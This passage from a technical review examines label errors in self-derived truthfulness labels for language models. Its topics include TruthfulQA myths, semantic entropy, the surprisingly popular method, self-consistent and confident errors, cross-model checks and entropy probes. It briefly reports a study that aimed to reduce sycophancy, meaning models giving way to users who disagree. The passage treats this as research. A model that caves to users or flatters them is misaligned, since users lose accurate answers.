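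Lin and colleagues considered whether their filtering had instead picked out questions whose odd wording confused large models. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. GPT-Neo/J, which was not used in the filtering, showed the same decline. These checks make wording an unlikely cause, though Lin and colleagues concede that subtler weaknesses related to meaning are harder to rule out.

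The training objective accounts for the decline, because it does not distinguish sentences that are common because they are true from those that are common because people like repeating them. A small model that has not yet learned the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis spreads its probability over vague continuations, many of them harmless. As it learns the text better, its probabilities approach the frequencies in the text, and the myth becomes the most likely continuation.

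The way a model picks its answer can then make the most probable answer the only one it gives. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so a myth with a probability of 0.7 comes out every time.

In a multiple-choice version, Lin and colleagues measured the share of probability each model gave to the true reference answers, without having the models generate answers. No model did significantly better than random guessing, so token probability would have been useless as a source of labels on these questions.

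### One myth, from samples to labels

Suppose a model answers the knuckle question ten times, with these invented results:

| Sampled answer | Count | Correct? | Label by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| You may develop arthritis | 8 | No | True |
| Nothing harmful happens | 1 | Yes | False |
| There is no good evidence of harm | 1 | Yes | False |

All ten labels are wrong. The two correct answers also fall into separate groups, because a lack of evidence for harm does not entail that there is no harm. This separation makes each correct answer look rarer.

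The semantic entropy is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230, or about 0.64. The earlier question about Australia's capital scored 0.90, although a majority vote labeled all ten of its answers correctly. A developer who discarded questions scoring above a cutoff between these two values would throw out the good labels and keep the bad ones.

Drawing more samples makes the myth more likely to be the majority answer. If the model gives the myth a probability of 0.8, the myth makes up more than half of ten samples 97% of the time, and more than half of a hundred samples almost always. In about one in nine sets of ten, every sample repeats the myth and the entropy is zero.

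Asking other models does not reliably correct these misconceptions, because they have learned from much the same text. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

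Models' wrong answers overlap much less in some subjects. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that, on most of its benchmarks, agreement between different models was a better way to choose among candidate answers than one model's agreement with itself. Models rarely agreed on the same wrong answer to competition mathematics problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, shared misconceptions kept the error rate from falling below about 3%.

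Shared training text may not be the only reason models agree. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, showed models random strings of 32 characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance, with correlations of up to 0.35.

### TruthfulQA scores today

Recent scores depend heavily on which version of the test a model took. In 2025 Lin and colleagues released a version with two options per question, a correct answer and the best incorrect one. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models come close to the human baseline on it. The best score on one public leaderboard in May 2026 was only 66.9%, but it came from a small open model, Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, so it is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do.

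Inverse scaling also looks less like a general rule than it did in 2021. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) counted the reference answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. Accuracy fell from 42% in the smallest GPT-2 to 36% in the largest. In the later Llama 2 models, it was 34% with 7 billion parameters, 43% with 13 billion and 37% with 70 billion, although Goel had to compress the largest model. These were all base models. Lin and colleagues had argued that training objectives other than imitation were more promising than scale, and the high scores of today's post-trained models fit that view. But the questions have been public since 2021, so some models' training data may have included the answers.

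A model may also score well because of how the answers are written. The original multiple-choice version had several options per question, and Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 that a small classifier could nearly match the best models without seeing the question, by looking for the odd one out and eliminating paraphrases. The two-option version was the response to this finding.

Namjoo and colleagues found that the new version gives answers away too. They trained a simple classifier on six features of the answer's wording:

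- how many negations it contains, and whether it opens with one
- how much it hedges
- its number of words, their average length and how varied they are

Without access to the question or any knowledge of the world, the classifier picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negations, which helps because the correct answer to a question that invites a myth is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues also cite a language model that reached 83% after training on the answer options alone, though that model could be using knowledge as well as style.

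Their repair, Audit-Prune, repeatedly removes the pair of answers that most reinforces the six cues, then restores pairs where this does no harm. The classifier's accuracy on the remaining 476 of 790 pairs is 52.2%. Fourteen open models ranked roughly the same on the pruned set as on the original, with a correlation of 0.915. The pruned set could still contain other cues. Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the options and checking a model's free-form answer against the reference.

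These cues can mislead a probe trained on TruthfulQA even if every label is correct. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine models and tested them on 131 new pairs in which the false answers, rather than the true ones, had the negations, hedges and extra length. Training on the pruned set instead of the full one raised accuracy from 26.7% to 45.0% with Llama-3.2-3B and from 43.5% to 58.0% with Phi-3.5-mini. Chance is 50%, so a classifier that scores well below that has learned something other than truth. Pruning made no significant difference on these pairs for four of the nine models, and no significant difference for any model on new questions with naturally written answers.

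### The surprisingly popular answer

Pollsters faced the problem of a majority that shares a misconception long before anyone sampled language models. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how other people will answer. Their method picks the answer that is more common than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

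One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city in that state. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who know this also tend to know that most others don't. People who vote "yes" expect nearly everyone to agree with them. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than its actual share of the vote, and "no" is "surprisingly popular", meaning that it gets more votes than predicted.

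Prelec and colleagues make this precise with two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 20 in 21 people would vote yes. If it is not, two in three will. Everyone knows these figures but not which world is real, and common knowledge favors "yes" by 7 to 5. Each person then receives a private piece of evidence and votes accordingly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a "yes" voter should give to "yes" is

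(20/21 × 7/12) / (20/21 × 7/12 + 2/3 × 5/12) = 2/3

That voter's prediction of the "yes" share averages over the two worlds:

2/3 × 20/21 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 6/7

A "no" voter gives "yes" a probability of 1/6, and by the same calculation predicts a "yes" share of 5/7. Two thirds of the voters say yes, so the average predicted share is 2/3 × 6/7 + 1/3 × 5/7 = 17/21, or 81%, while the actual share is 67%. "No" wins because it gets 33% of the vote, more than the predicted 19%. The real figures were similar. RetailWire, a trade publication, reports that about a third of a group of MIT students answered correctly, compared with a predicted 23%.

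A second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, shows why the predictions are necessary. The correct answer is yes, and Prelec and colleagues chose the odds so that the votes and the voters' confidence are exactly the same as before.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
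| Predicted to vote yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

No rule that uses only the first three rows can get both questions right. Prelec and colleagues prove this in general for an unlimited number of ideal respondents. This is a problem for self-derived labels, because most of them are based on agreement and confidence.

The surprisingly popular method is guaranteed to find the correct answer to a yes-or-no question if a great many respondents report honestly, reason correctly from shared background knowledge, and have private evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed. The correct answer then gets a larger share of the vote than it would if the other answer were true. Respondents' predictions of its share fall between these two values, so on average they underestimate the actual share. With more than two options, the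 proof also requires that people who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than everyone else does.

Real respondents can fall short of this. Someone who has no idea how others will vote may predict an even split, which only moves the result towards an ordinary majority vote. But if the available evidence is misleading, the method will return the wrong answer that the evidence supports.

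Prelec and colleagues tested people on state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Across 490 items, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It made 48% fewer errors on state capitals but only 14% fewer on trivia, where people mostly predicted that answers would split almost evenly.

### Surprise as a signal in language models

Goel adapted the idea to a single model, without asking it for predictions. He divided each answer's probability given the question by its probability given only a question mark, and chose the answer with the highest ratio. This favors answers that the question makes more likely over those that are likely regardless of the question.

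On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 34% to 58% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 36% to 52% in the largest GPT-2. Much of the Llama gain may have little to do with surprise, because correcting the ordinary probabilities for answer length brought that model to 54% by itself. The same correction did nothing for GPT-2. The same Llama model's accuracy rose from 33% to 73% on questions labeled "misconceptions" but fell from 75% to 8% on those labeled "misinformation." Goel notes that in many of the categories where the ratio did worse, the reference answer is "I have no comment."

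Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the original method, which uses predictions. They drew 25 answers per question from each of five open models and asked the models what percentage of language models would answer yes. The surprisingly popular answer was not reliably better than a single sample. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no factual questions, it scored within about two percentage points of a majority vote for every model, well inside the margin of error for 100 questions.

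On 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, choosing the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the signal pointed away from the truth. But the individual models' majority votes were right on only 9% to 29% of these questions, so reversing those votes would have scored about as well. The result may only show that the surprisingly popular answer was usually the same as the majority answer.

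One reason to expect this is that ten samples from one model come from the same weights, so a sample that gives the minority answer differs from the rest only by chance. The people who answered "no" about Philadelphia, by contrast, had evidence that the others lacked. Suppose 80% of samples repeat the arthritis myth. The method selects the true answer if the model predicts that 90% will repeat it, and selects the myth if the model predicts 70%. If the model predicted its own answers perfectly, the predicted and actual shares would be equal, and the method would have no basis for choosing an answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models predict vote shares much better than they judge their own correctness.

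A crowd of different models comes closer to the original setting, but the results are no better. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) prove that, in their model of such a crowd, the surprisingly popular method gives the correct answer no greater expected advantage than a majority vote does. They argue that language models have less of the systematic bias that the method exploits in people. However, the predictions used in the paper come from how often models agree over a whole set of questions. These predictions cannot reflect an informed person's knowledge that most people get the Philadelphia question wrong, so the proof has little bearing on myths.

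Liu's *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* tested a related scoring rule with four models on 871 code-review items. The rule was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote, and a small trial that included TruthfulQA questions showed the same pattern. But the rule reduced calibration error by 21% to 32%, so it may be more useful for deciding how far to trust a label than for choosing one.

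The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec devised in 2004, rewards people for answers that are more common than the group predicted, and for accurate predictions. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used it as a reinforcement learning reward to try to stop a model from giving way to users who disagree with it. They treated a group of samples from the model as the respondents and used no reference answers in training. On true-or-false questions, the share of answers that changed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. They state that the reward draws out the model's own belief, which may be wrong. The reward could therefore also teach a model to stand by the arthritis answer when a user rightly objects.

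## Confident errors that repeated sampling misses

A model can repeat a wrong answer in every sample even if the error doesn't come from a popular misconception. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call such mistakes self-consistent errors and define them by whether the samples agree, whatever the cause. They get the model's main answer by greedy decoding, then draw 15 more answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.5. If the main answer is wrong and all 15 samples have the same meaning, the error is self-consistent. If even one sample has a different meaning, the error is inconsistent. They compare meanings using the same method as semantic entropy.

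A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, so unanimous samples don't always mean the model is close to certain. Suppose a one-word wrong answer has a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative has 0.2. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the wrong answer to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. All 15 samples then give the wrong answer about 40% of the time, compared with 3.5% at temperature 1. A developer who samples at a low temperature will therefore label more unanimous wrong answers "true".

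Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used science exam questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly with size. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for current ones.

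If the trend continues, disagreement among samples will reveal a smaller share of the remaining errors. Suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, while a larger model makes 100 of each. Disagreement can reveal three quarters of the small model's errors but only half of the larger model's. A rule based on agreement would label 100 false answers "true" for either model, even though the larger model is more accurate.

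### Detectors tested on self-consistent errors

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several scores separate right answers from each kind of error. For each model and question set, they made two test sets of the same size, one whose wrong answers were all self-consistent errors and one whose wrong answers were all inconsistent errors. The table gives the average AUROC over both question sets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

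| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.10 |

Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The best probes, trained on the same question set, scored 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent errors and 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent ones.

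Much of semantic entropy's loss comes from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. If a wrong answer is included in the test set only if all its samples agree, its entropy is 0 or close to it, and no right answer can score below 0. AUROC counts a tie as half, so if every error has an entropy of exactly 0, the AUROC is half the share of right answers that also have an entropy of 0. It would be 0.45 if 90% of the right answers were unanimous, and it could never exceed 0.5. Two of the eight scores were slightly above 0.5, probably because Tan and colleagues computed the entropy from ten samples but chose the errors using fifteen.

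The inconsistent set makes semantic entropy look better than it is for the same reason, since every error in it had at least one sample that gave a different answer. Performance on a model's ordinary mix of errors lies between the results for the two sets. If half of the errors were self-consistent, the two averages in the table would combine to give an AUROC of 0.67.

The losses of the other detectors are stronger evidence that self-consistent errors are hard to recognise. Token probability is partly tied to the selection, because a high-probability answer is also likely to recur. But P(True) and the probes were not used to choose the errors, and their scores still fell by between 0.10 and 0.14. Tan and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states may not contain enough information to detect these errors. However, an AUROC of 0.81 is still far above chance, so the states contain some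 useful information.

Extracting that information required reference answers, which a grader used to identify the self-consistent errors in the probes' training data. If the labels had come from agreement among the model's own answers, every one of those errors would have been labeled "true".

### Errors on questions the model can answer

Tan and colleagues do not settle what causes self-consistent errors, but they suggest misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training. Neither explanation fits well when the model answers the same question correctly under another prompt. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) documented such confident errors, and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) extended the work.

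Both papers begin by testing whether the model knows the answer. After seeing three worked examples, the model answers each question six times, once with the most probable tokens and five times with random sampling. It counts as knowing the answer if all six attempts match the reference answer. In *HACK*, three base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters passed this test on about two thirds of TriviaQA questions and a third of Natural Questions, a set of queries that people typed into Google.

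The next step changes the prompt but not the question. One prompt adds a child's request for help with a school project. Another describes two students who only need to pass a test, and contains deliberate spelling mistakes. *HACK* adds more ordinary prompts, including plain instructions to be accurate. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the first test, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and meticulously accurate. The models got between 4% and 14% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the prompt and the question set.

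To count the confident errors among these, Simhi and colleagues used three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the second most probable token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cutoff that misclassified the fewest answers in a set with equal numbers of right and wrong ones. A developer with reference answers could hardly choose a better cutoff. Even with these cutoffs, Simhi and colleagues found in *HACK* that 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions counted as confident. Given the error rates under ordinary prompts, such errors occur on at most about 5% of the questions a model knows.

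Post-training made the errors more confident. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues report that about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the post-trained version's errors had one of at least 0.9. Gemma 2's errors were at least as confident in the 27-billion-parameter version as in the 9-billion-parameter one.

Some of the published examples suggest that the counts are too high. Asked who played the mother in *Lost in Space*, the post-trained version of Gemma answered "Molly Parker", which was marked wrong because the reference answer was June Lockhart. Lockhart played the part in the 1960s series and Parker in the 2018 remake. The base Gemma model gave "species richness" as the measure of the number of species in an area, which is more exact than the reference answer, "biodiversity". When Simhi and colleagues checked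 40 errors by hand for *HACK*, they found only one that was unfairly marked. But unfairly marked answers probably make up a larger share of the confident errors than of errors overall, because a model tends to be more confident when it is right.

Confident errors recurred across prompts more often than random errors did, so they were not just noise at the edge of the cutoff. Of all the confident errors made under either the child's prompt or the Alice and Bob prompt, 7% to 36% occurred under both. For random sets of errors of the same size, the overlap was 2% to 13%. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* also makes a stricter comparison, using the least confident errors instead of random ones. When confidence was measured by token probability, the overlap in post-trained models averaged 29% for confident errors and 15% for the least confident. In base models the averages were closer, at 27% and 22%. Errors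 that recur in this way lead to systematic label errors.

Still, most confident errors did not recur under the other prompt. Sampling under several wordings would therefore catch some errors that repeated sampling under one wording misses. A developer who used only one wording could label either the polar bear or the Arctic fox "true", depending on the prompt.

Methods that make a model abstain when it is uncertain miss many confident errors. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues scored each method by the share of confident errors it caught. Methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones, and prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer did worst. A probe on the model's activations did nearly as well on confident errors as on other errors, and it improved further when confident errors made up 65% of the errors it trained on.

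Simhi and colleagues also tried steering, which shifts a model's activations in the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of errors on questions the model had answered correctly before, and 5% to 7% on questions the model had never answered correctly. The difference supports the distinction between knowledge a model lacks and knowledge it has but fails to use, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

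### Wrong, missing and unused knowledge

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) test whether a model can reach the right answer at all by asking it each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings. An error is recoverable if any version produces the right answer, and unrecoverable if no version does and the model never expresses doubt. They call unrecoverable errors "confabulations", which is confusing because Farquhar and colleagues used that word for wrong answers that change with the random seed.

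In tests of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 62% of errors were recoverable and 36% were not. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction allowing the model to say "I don't know", the unrecoverable share fell to 4%, and in 32% of the errors the model now expressed uncertainty at least once. So the models could often signal that they lacked an answer, but only when told they could.

The few unrecoverable errors left after that invitation were the hardest to detect. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of them on average, compared with 36% of the recoverable errors. The methods corrected about 30% of the recoverable errors they had detected and 2% of the unrecoverable ones.

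Rewording a question can show that a model is unsure without showing which of its answers is right. The standard for calling an error "recoverable" is lenient, since one right answer among all the versions is enough. Among recoverable errors, the median share of paraphrases that produced the right answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, so for at least half of these questions the right answer did not win a majority among the paraphrases.

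Stronger models also make some errors even when they can recall the facts needed to answer correctly. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions that require a model to choose which of two similar scientists fits a description. The description fits both, except for one fact that rules out the wrong scientist. Two separate questions test whether the model can recall the facts it needs. The error rates of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, each tested with more and less reasoning, ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning chose the wrong scientist 10.3% of the time, and in 53% of those cases it answered both recall questions correctly.

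When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings, and the highest error rate was 3.4%. So the models could compare the candidates well enough, but had difficulty retrieving the decisive fact and applying it. Hu and colleagues argue that a strong association, such as one between a scientist and an award, overrides the fact that rules the scientist out. Every model did better when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, so the wrong candidate's fame does not explain the errors.

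These questions also test semantic entropy without the selection problem in Tan and colleagues' comparison, because Hu and colleagues did not choose the errors by agreement among samples. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53 over all the questions and 0.52 over those where the model had learned both facts. The questions are deliberately misleading, so these figures are a poor estimate of performance in everyday use, but they show that semantic entropy can fall close to chance even when errors aren't selected for agreement. A detector that compared the answers with the scientists' full profiles reached 0.99.

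In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) use repeated sampling and tests of the model's knowledge to sort errors by cause into four groups. The table leaves out a few errors they did not assign to any cause.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Trivia | Pairs of scientists | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned a false answer | 48% | 5% | 7% |
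| Missing knowledge | The model has no settled answer | 37% | 43% | 21% |
| Distraction | Something in the question triggers a stronger but irrelevant association | 11% | 35% | 47% |
| Unstable inference | Small changes lead to different answers | 2% | 15% | 20% |

The tests differed between question sets, so Tong and colleagues warn against comparing the columns closely. In the trivia column, wrong knowledge is the largest category, and self-derived labels handle it worst. Outside evidence is the most direct way to detect it, whereas unstable inference and missing knowledge usually leave signs in the samples.

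Tong and colleagues propose a detector for errors caused by distraction, which works by removing words from the question. In their example, the question is which of two musicians recorded for Warner Bros. but did not play with an act called the All-Stars. The answer is Rod Stewart, but a model may choose Eric Clapton because it associates him more strongly with the record label. The detector removes the phrase that the choice depends on most and measures how the model's preference between the two names changes. This often moves the model towards the right answer if it was wrong, but tends to leave it without a clear preference if it was right.

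With Llama-3.1-8B, this detector had an AUROC of 0.91 on pairs of scientists where the model knew the facts, and 0.95 on trivia. The trivia result is hard to explain by distraction alone, because Tong and colleagues attribute only 11% of trivia errors to it, so the detector may also be detecting something else. It also has to be trained on answers already labeled right or wrong against a reference, so it cannot produce labels without them.

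### Related questions and misleading context

Another way to test a confident answer is to add misleading context, such as messages from other agents who agree on a wrong answer. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with 995 questions that a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly in all 30 samples. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

Xu and colleagues expected a model to hold on to a fact better if it also knew related facts. They wrote about eight related questions for each fact and combined the results in a score:

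score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is the share of samples that answer the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same shares for the m related questions. If the model always answers the original question correctly and scores 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 on four related ones, the product is 0.36 and the score is its fourth root, 0.77. Agreement on the original question alone would give a score of 1.

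They then compared the 35% of facts with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest, using milder pressure than in the first test. Under pressure from other agents, accuracy in three ordinary models fell by 16% to 19% on the high-scoring facts and by 26% to 29% on the low-scoring ones. In a model trained to reason before answering, accuracy fell by 11% and 23%, respectively. Asking a model to reconsider its answer reduced the drop in most cases, but asking it to reason step by step sometimes increased it.

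The experiment is good evidence that answers with perfect agreement across repeated samples can differ greatly in how easily they change, but it does not yet provide a way to find confident errors. Every answer it tested was initially correct. A rule that marked an answer "false" whenever misleading context changed it would have rejected about two thirds of the correct answers in the first test. The score also requires reference answers for the related questions. A model may answer many questions about a subject correctly and still be wrong about one fact, such as which Australian city is the capital.

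### Checking answers with another model

A different model may not share the error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions that both could answer and found that the models' errors overlapped by 9% to 16%. That is low but more than chance would produce, since two models that each made independent errors on 10% of the questions would overlap by about 5%.

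*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both miss a multiple-choice question. Agreement was substantially higher between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. Better models therefore seem to be converging on the same mistakes, which would make them less useful for checking each other.

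The two findings are compatible because they are measured differently. Suppose one model makes 100 self-consistent errors. A second model answers 60 of those questions correctly, gives the same wrong answer as the first on 20, and gives a different wrong answer on the other 20. Of the 20 shared wrong answers, the second model gives 10 consistently. Tan and colleagues would count a 10% overlap, but the models agree on half of the 40 questions that both got wrong. Multiple-choice questions also raise agreement, because they have fewer possible wrong answers than open questions. With four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time.

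The effect on labels depends on which errors the models share, and a second model is most likely to repeat imitative falsehoods. In the earlier invented example, 700 answers were confident and 70 of those were wrong, including 60 about common myths. Suppose a developer keeps only the answers that a second model also gives consistently, and these include 600 of the 630 right ones. If the second model repeats a tenth of the errors, regardless of subject, 7 of the 607 remaining labels are wrong, or about 1%. If it repeats 48 of the 60 myths and none of the other errors, 48 of the 648 remaining labels are wrong, or about 7%, and all 48 are about myths.

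Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at MIT, turned disagreement between models into a score in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. It starts from a measure of how similar two answers are in meaning, and uses three quantities:

- own disagreement = 1 − the average similarity among the model's own answers
- total uncertainty = 1 − the average similarity between its answers and those of other models
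- disagreement between models = total uncertainty − own disagreement

Suppose a model always answers "Sydney" to the question about Australia's capital. Similarity is 1 for the same city and 0 for different ones, so the disagreement among the model's own answers is 0. If three of four other models always answer "Canberra" and the fourth always answers "Sydney", the average similarity between the first model's answers and theirs is 0.25. Total uncertainty and disagreement between models are both 0.75, so the score flags an error that semantic entropy misses.

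Hamidieh and colleagues tested the method on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer, and ten tasks that included question answering, translation and summarization. They compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one, so the total number of answers was the same. Total uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones better than disagreement among a single model's answers did. Among the 5% of answers where a model's own samples disagreed least, the wrong ones showed significantly more disagreement between models than the right ones. This difference shrank as disagreement among the model's own samples grew. The results support consulting other models when a model's own samples agree, whereas an earlier method by Xue and colleagues consulted a second model only at intermediate levels of agreement.

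The score's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the other models. If all five wrongly answer "Sydney", disagreement between models is 0, so the score misses the error. If only one model names the right capital and the other four answer "Sydney", the right answer gets a score of 1, the highest possible. A developer who used the score to assign labels would label that correct answer "false".

Tan and colleagues use a second model in a way that does not depend on its own answer. They feed it the question and the first model's answer, train a probe on its activations, and combine that probe's score with the score from the first model's probe:

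score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

They choose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, that works best on a separate set of questions. Over the same four models and two question sets, the average AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.81 to 0.86 when the probes were trained on the same question set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when they were trained on the other set. The second model needs to process the answer only once, so this takes much less compute than sampling from several models.

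Tan and colleagues also tried different second models when checking Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions. The first model's probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825.

| Second model | Weight λ | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.25 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.50 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 1.00 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.879 |

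In this comparison, the second model's size mattered more than its independence from the first. Switching from Qwen to Llama added about 0.01 at either size, while moving from the small model to the large one added about 0.03. With the large Qwen model, the best weight was 1, so the combined score did not use the first model's probe. Much of the gain may therefore come from using a stronger second model, which the developer of the strongest available model cannot do.

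## Probes trained to predict semantic entropy

The probes that best detected self-consistent errors were trained on answers graded against a reference. To avoid needing references, Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy, a label derived entirely from the model's own answers. They also trained a second set of probes on correctness labels, so the effects of the two labels can be compared.

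### From ten samples to a linear classifier

For each training question, Kossen and colleagues had the model answer by greedy decoding and stored its activations at one token. They tried both the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and the last token of the answer. They then drew ten more answers at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning and computed the discrete semantic entropy.

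To split the entropies into "low" and "high", the rule picks the threshold that minimizes the following sum, where L and H are the average entropies below and above it:

Σ_low (SE − L)² + Σ_high (SE − H)²

Suppose six training questions have entropies of 0, 0, 0.64, 0.90, 1.60 and 2.00. Splitting them after the third gives a total of 0.89. Splitting them after the fourth gives 0.71, the lowest of any split, so four questions count as "low" and two as "high". The earlier knuckle and Australian examples had entropies of 0.64 and 0.90, so a mostly wrong set of samples and a mostly right one both get the label "low".

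The probe itself is a logistic regression:

P(high entropy) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The list h contains the stored activations (4,096 numbers per layer in the smallest Llama 2 model), and w·h is the sum of these activations, each multiplied by its weight. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, using about 2,000 questions when the answers are short. The trained probe needs only one answer from the model, or none if it uses the activations at the end of the question.

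The exact threshold mattered little, and splitting the questions into equal halves worked almost as well. Using graded labels instead of "high" and "low" brought no improvement in early trials.

### Results within and across question sets

Kossen and colleagues tested five models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 families on four question sets. The probes predicted whether entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and did only slightly worse when applied before the model began to answer. When the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's estimates also fell, even though the probe had been trained on questions without passages.

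Entropy probes and correctness probes identified wrong answers about equally well on new questions from the set that supplied the training data. The average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.0 points in favor of correctness probes to 2.8 points in favor of entropy probes, depending on the model and the length of the answers. On question sets that neither probe had trained on, entropy probes did better in every case, by 2.2 to 10.5 points. Sampling ten answers and computing the entropy directly worked better than either kind of probe.

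Entropy labels have performed less well on newer models. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of probe on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on held-out questions from the same set. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Question set | Semantic entropy from ten samples | Entropy probe | Correctness probe |
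|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA (medical exams) | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

The correctness probe did clearly better on two of the three sets. These figures don't cover unseen question sets, where the entropy probe did better in 2024.

### Two explanations for the advantage on unseen questions

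Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy is easier to predict than correctness because it is a property of the model, while correctness depends on facts outside the model and on a grader that makes mistakes. As evidence, they note that their probes predicted entropy with a much higher AUROC than the correctness probes had for correctness.

Part of that ease comes from the form of the questions. If the answers to a yes-or-no question have only two possible meanings, their entropy cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69, even when the model answers at random. With a threshold above 0.69, as in the six-question example, every such question gets the label "low", so a probe can score well just by recognizing yes-or-no questions. Kossen and colleagues suspect that this happened on BioASQ, which contains many yes-or-no questions and where even the early layers of Llama 2 7B predicted entropy very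 well. Such a threshold also creates a systematic label error, because random guesses enter the training data as confident answers.

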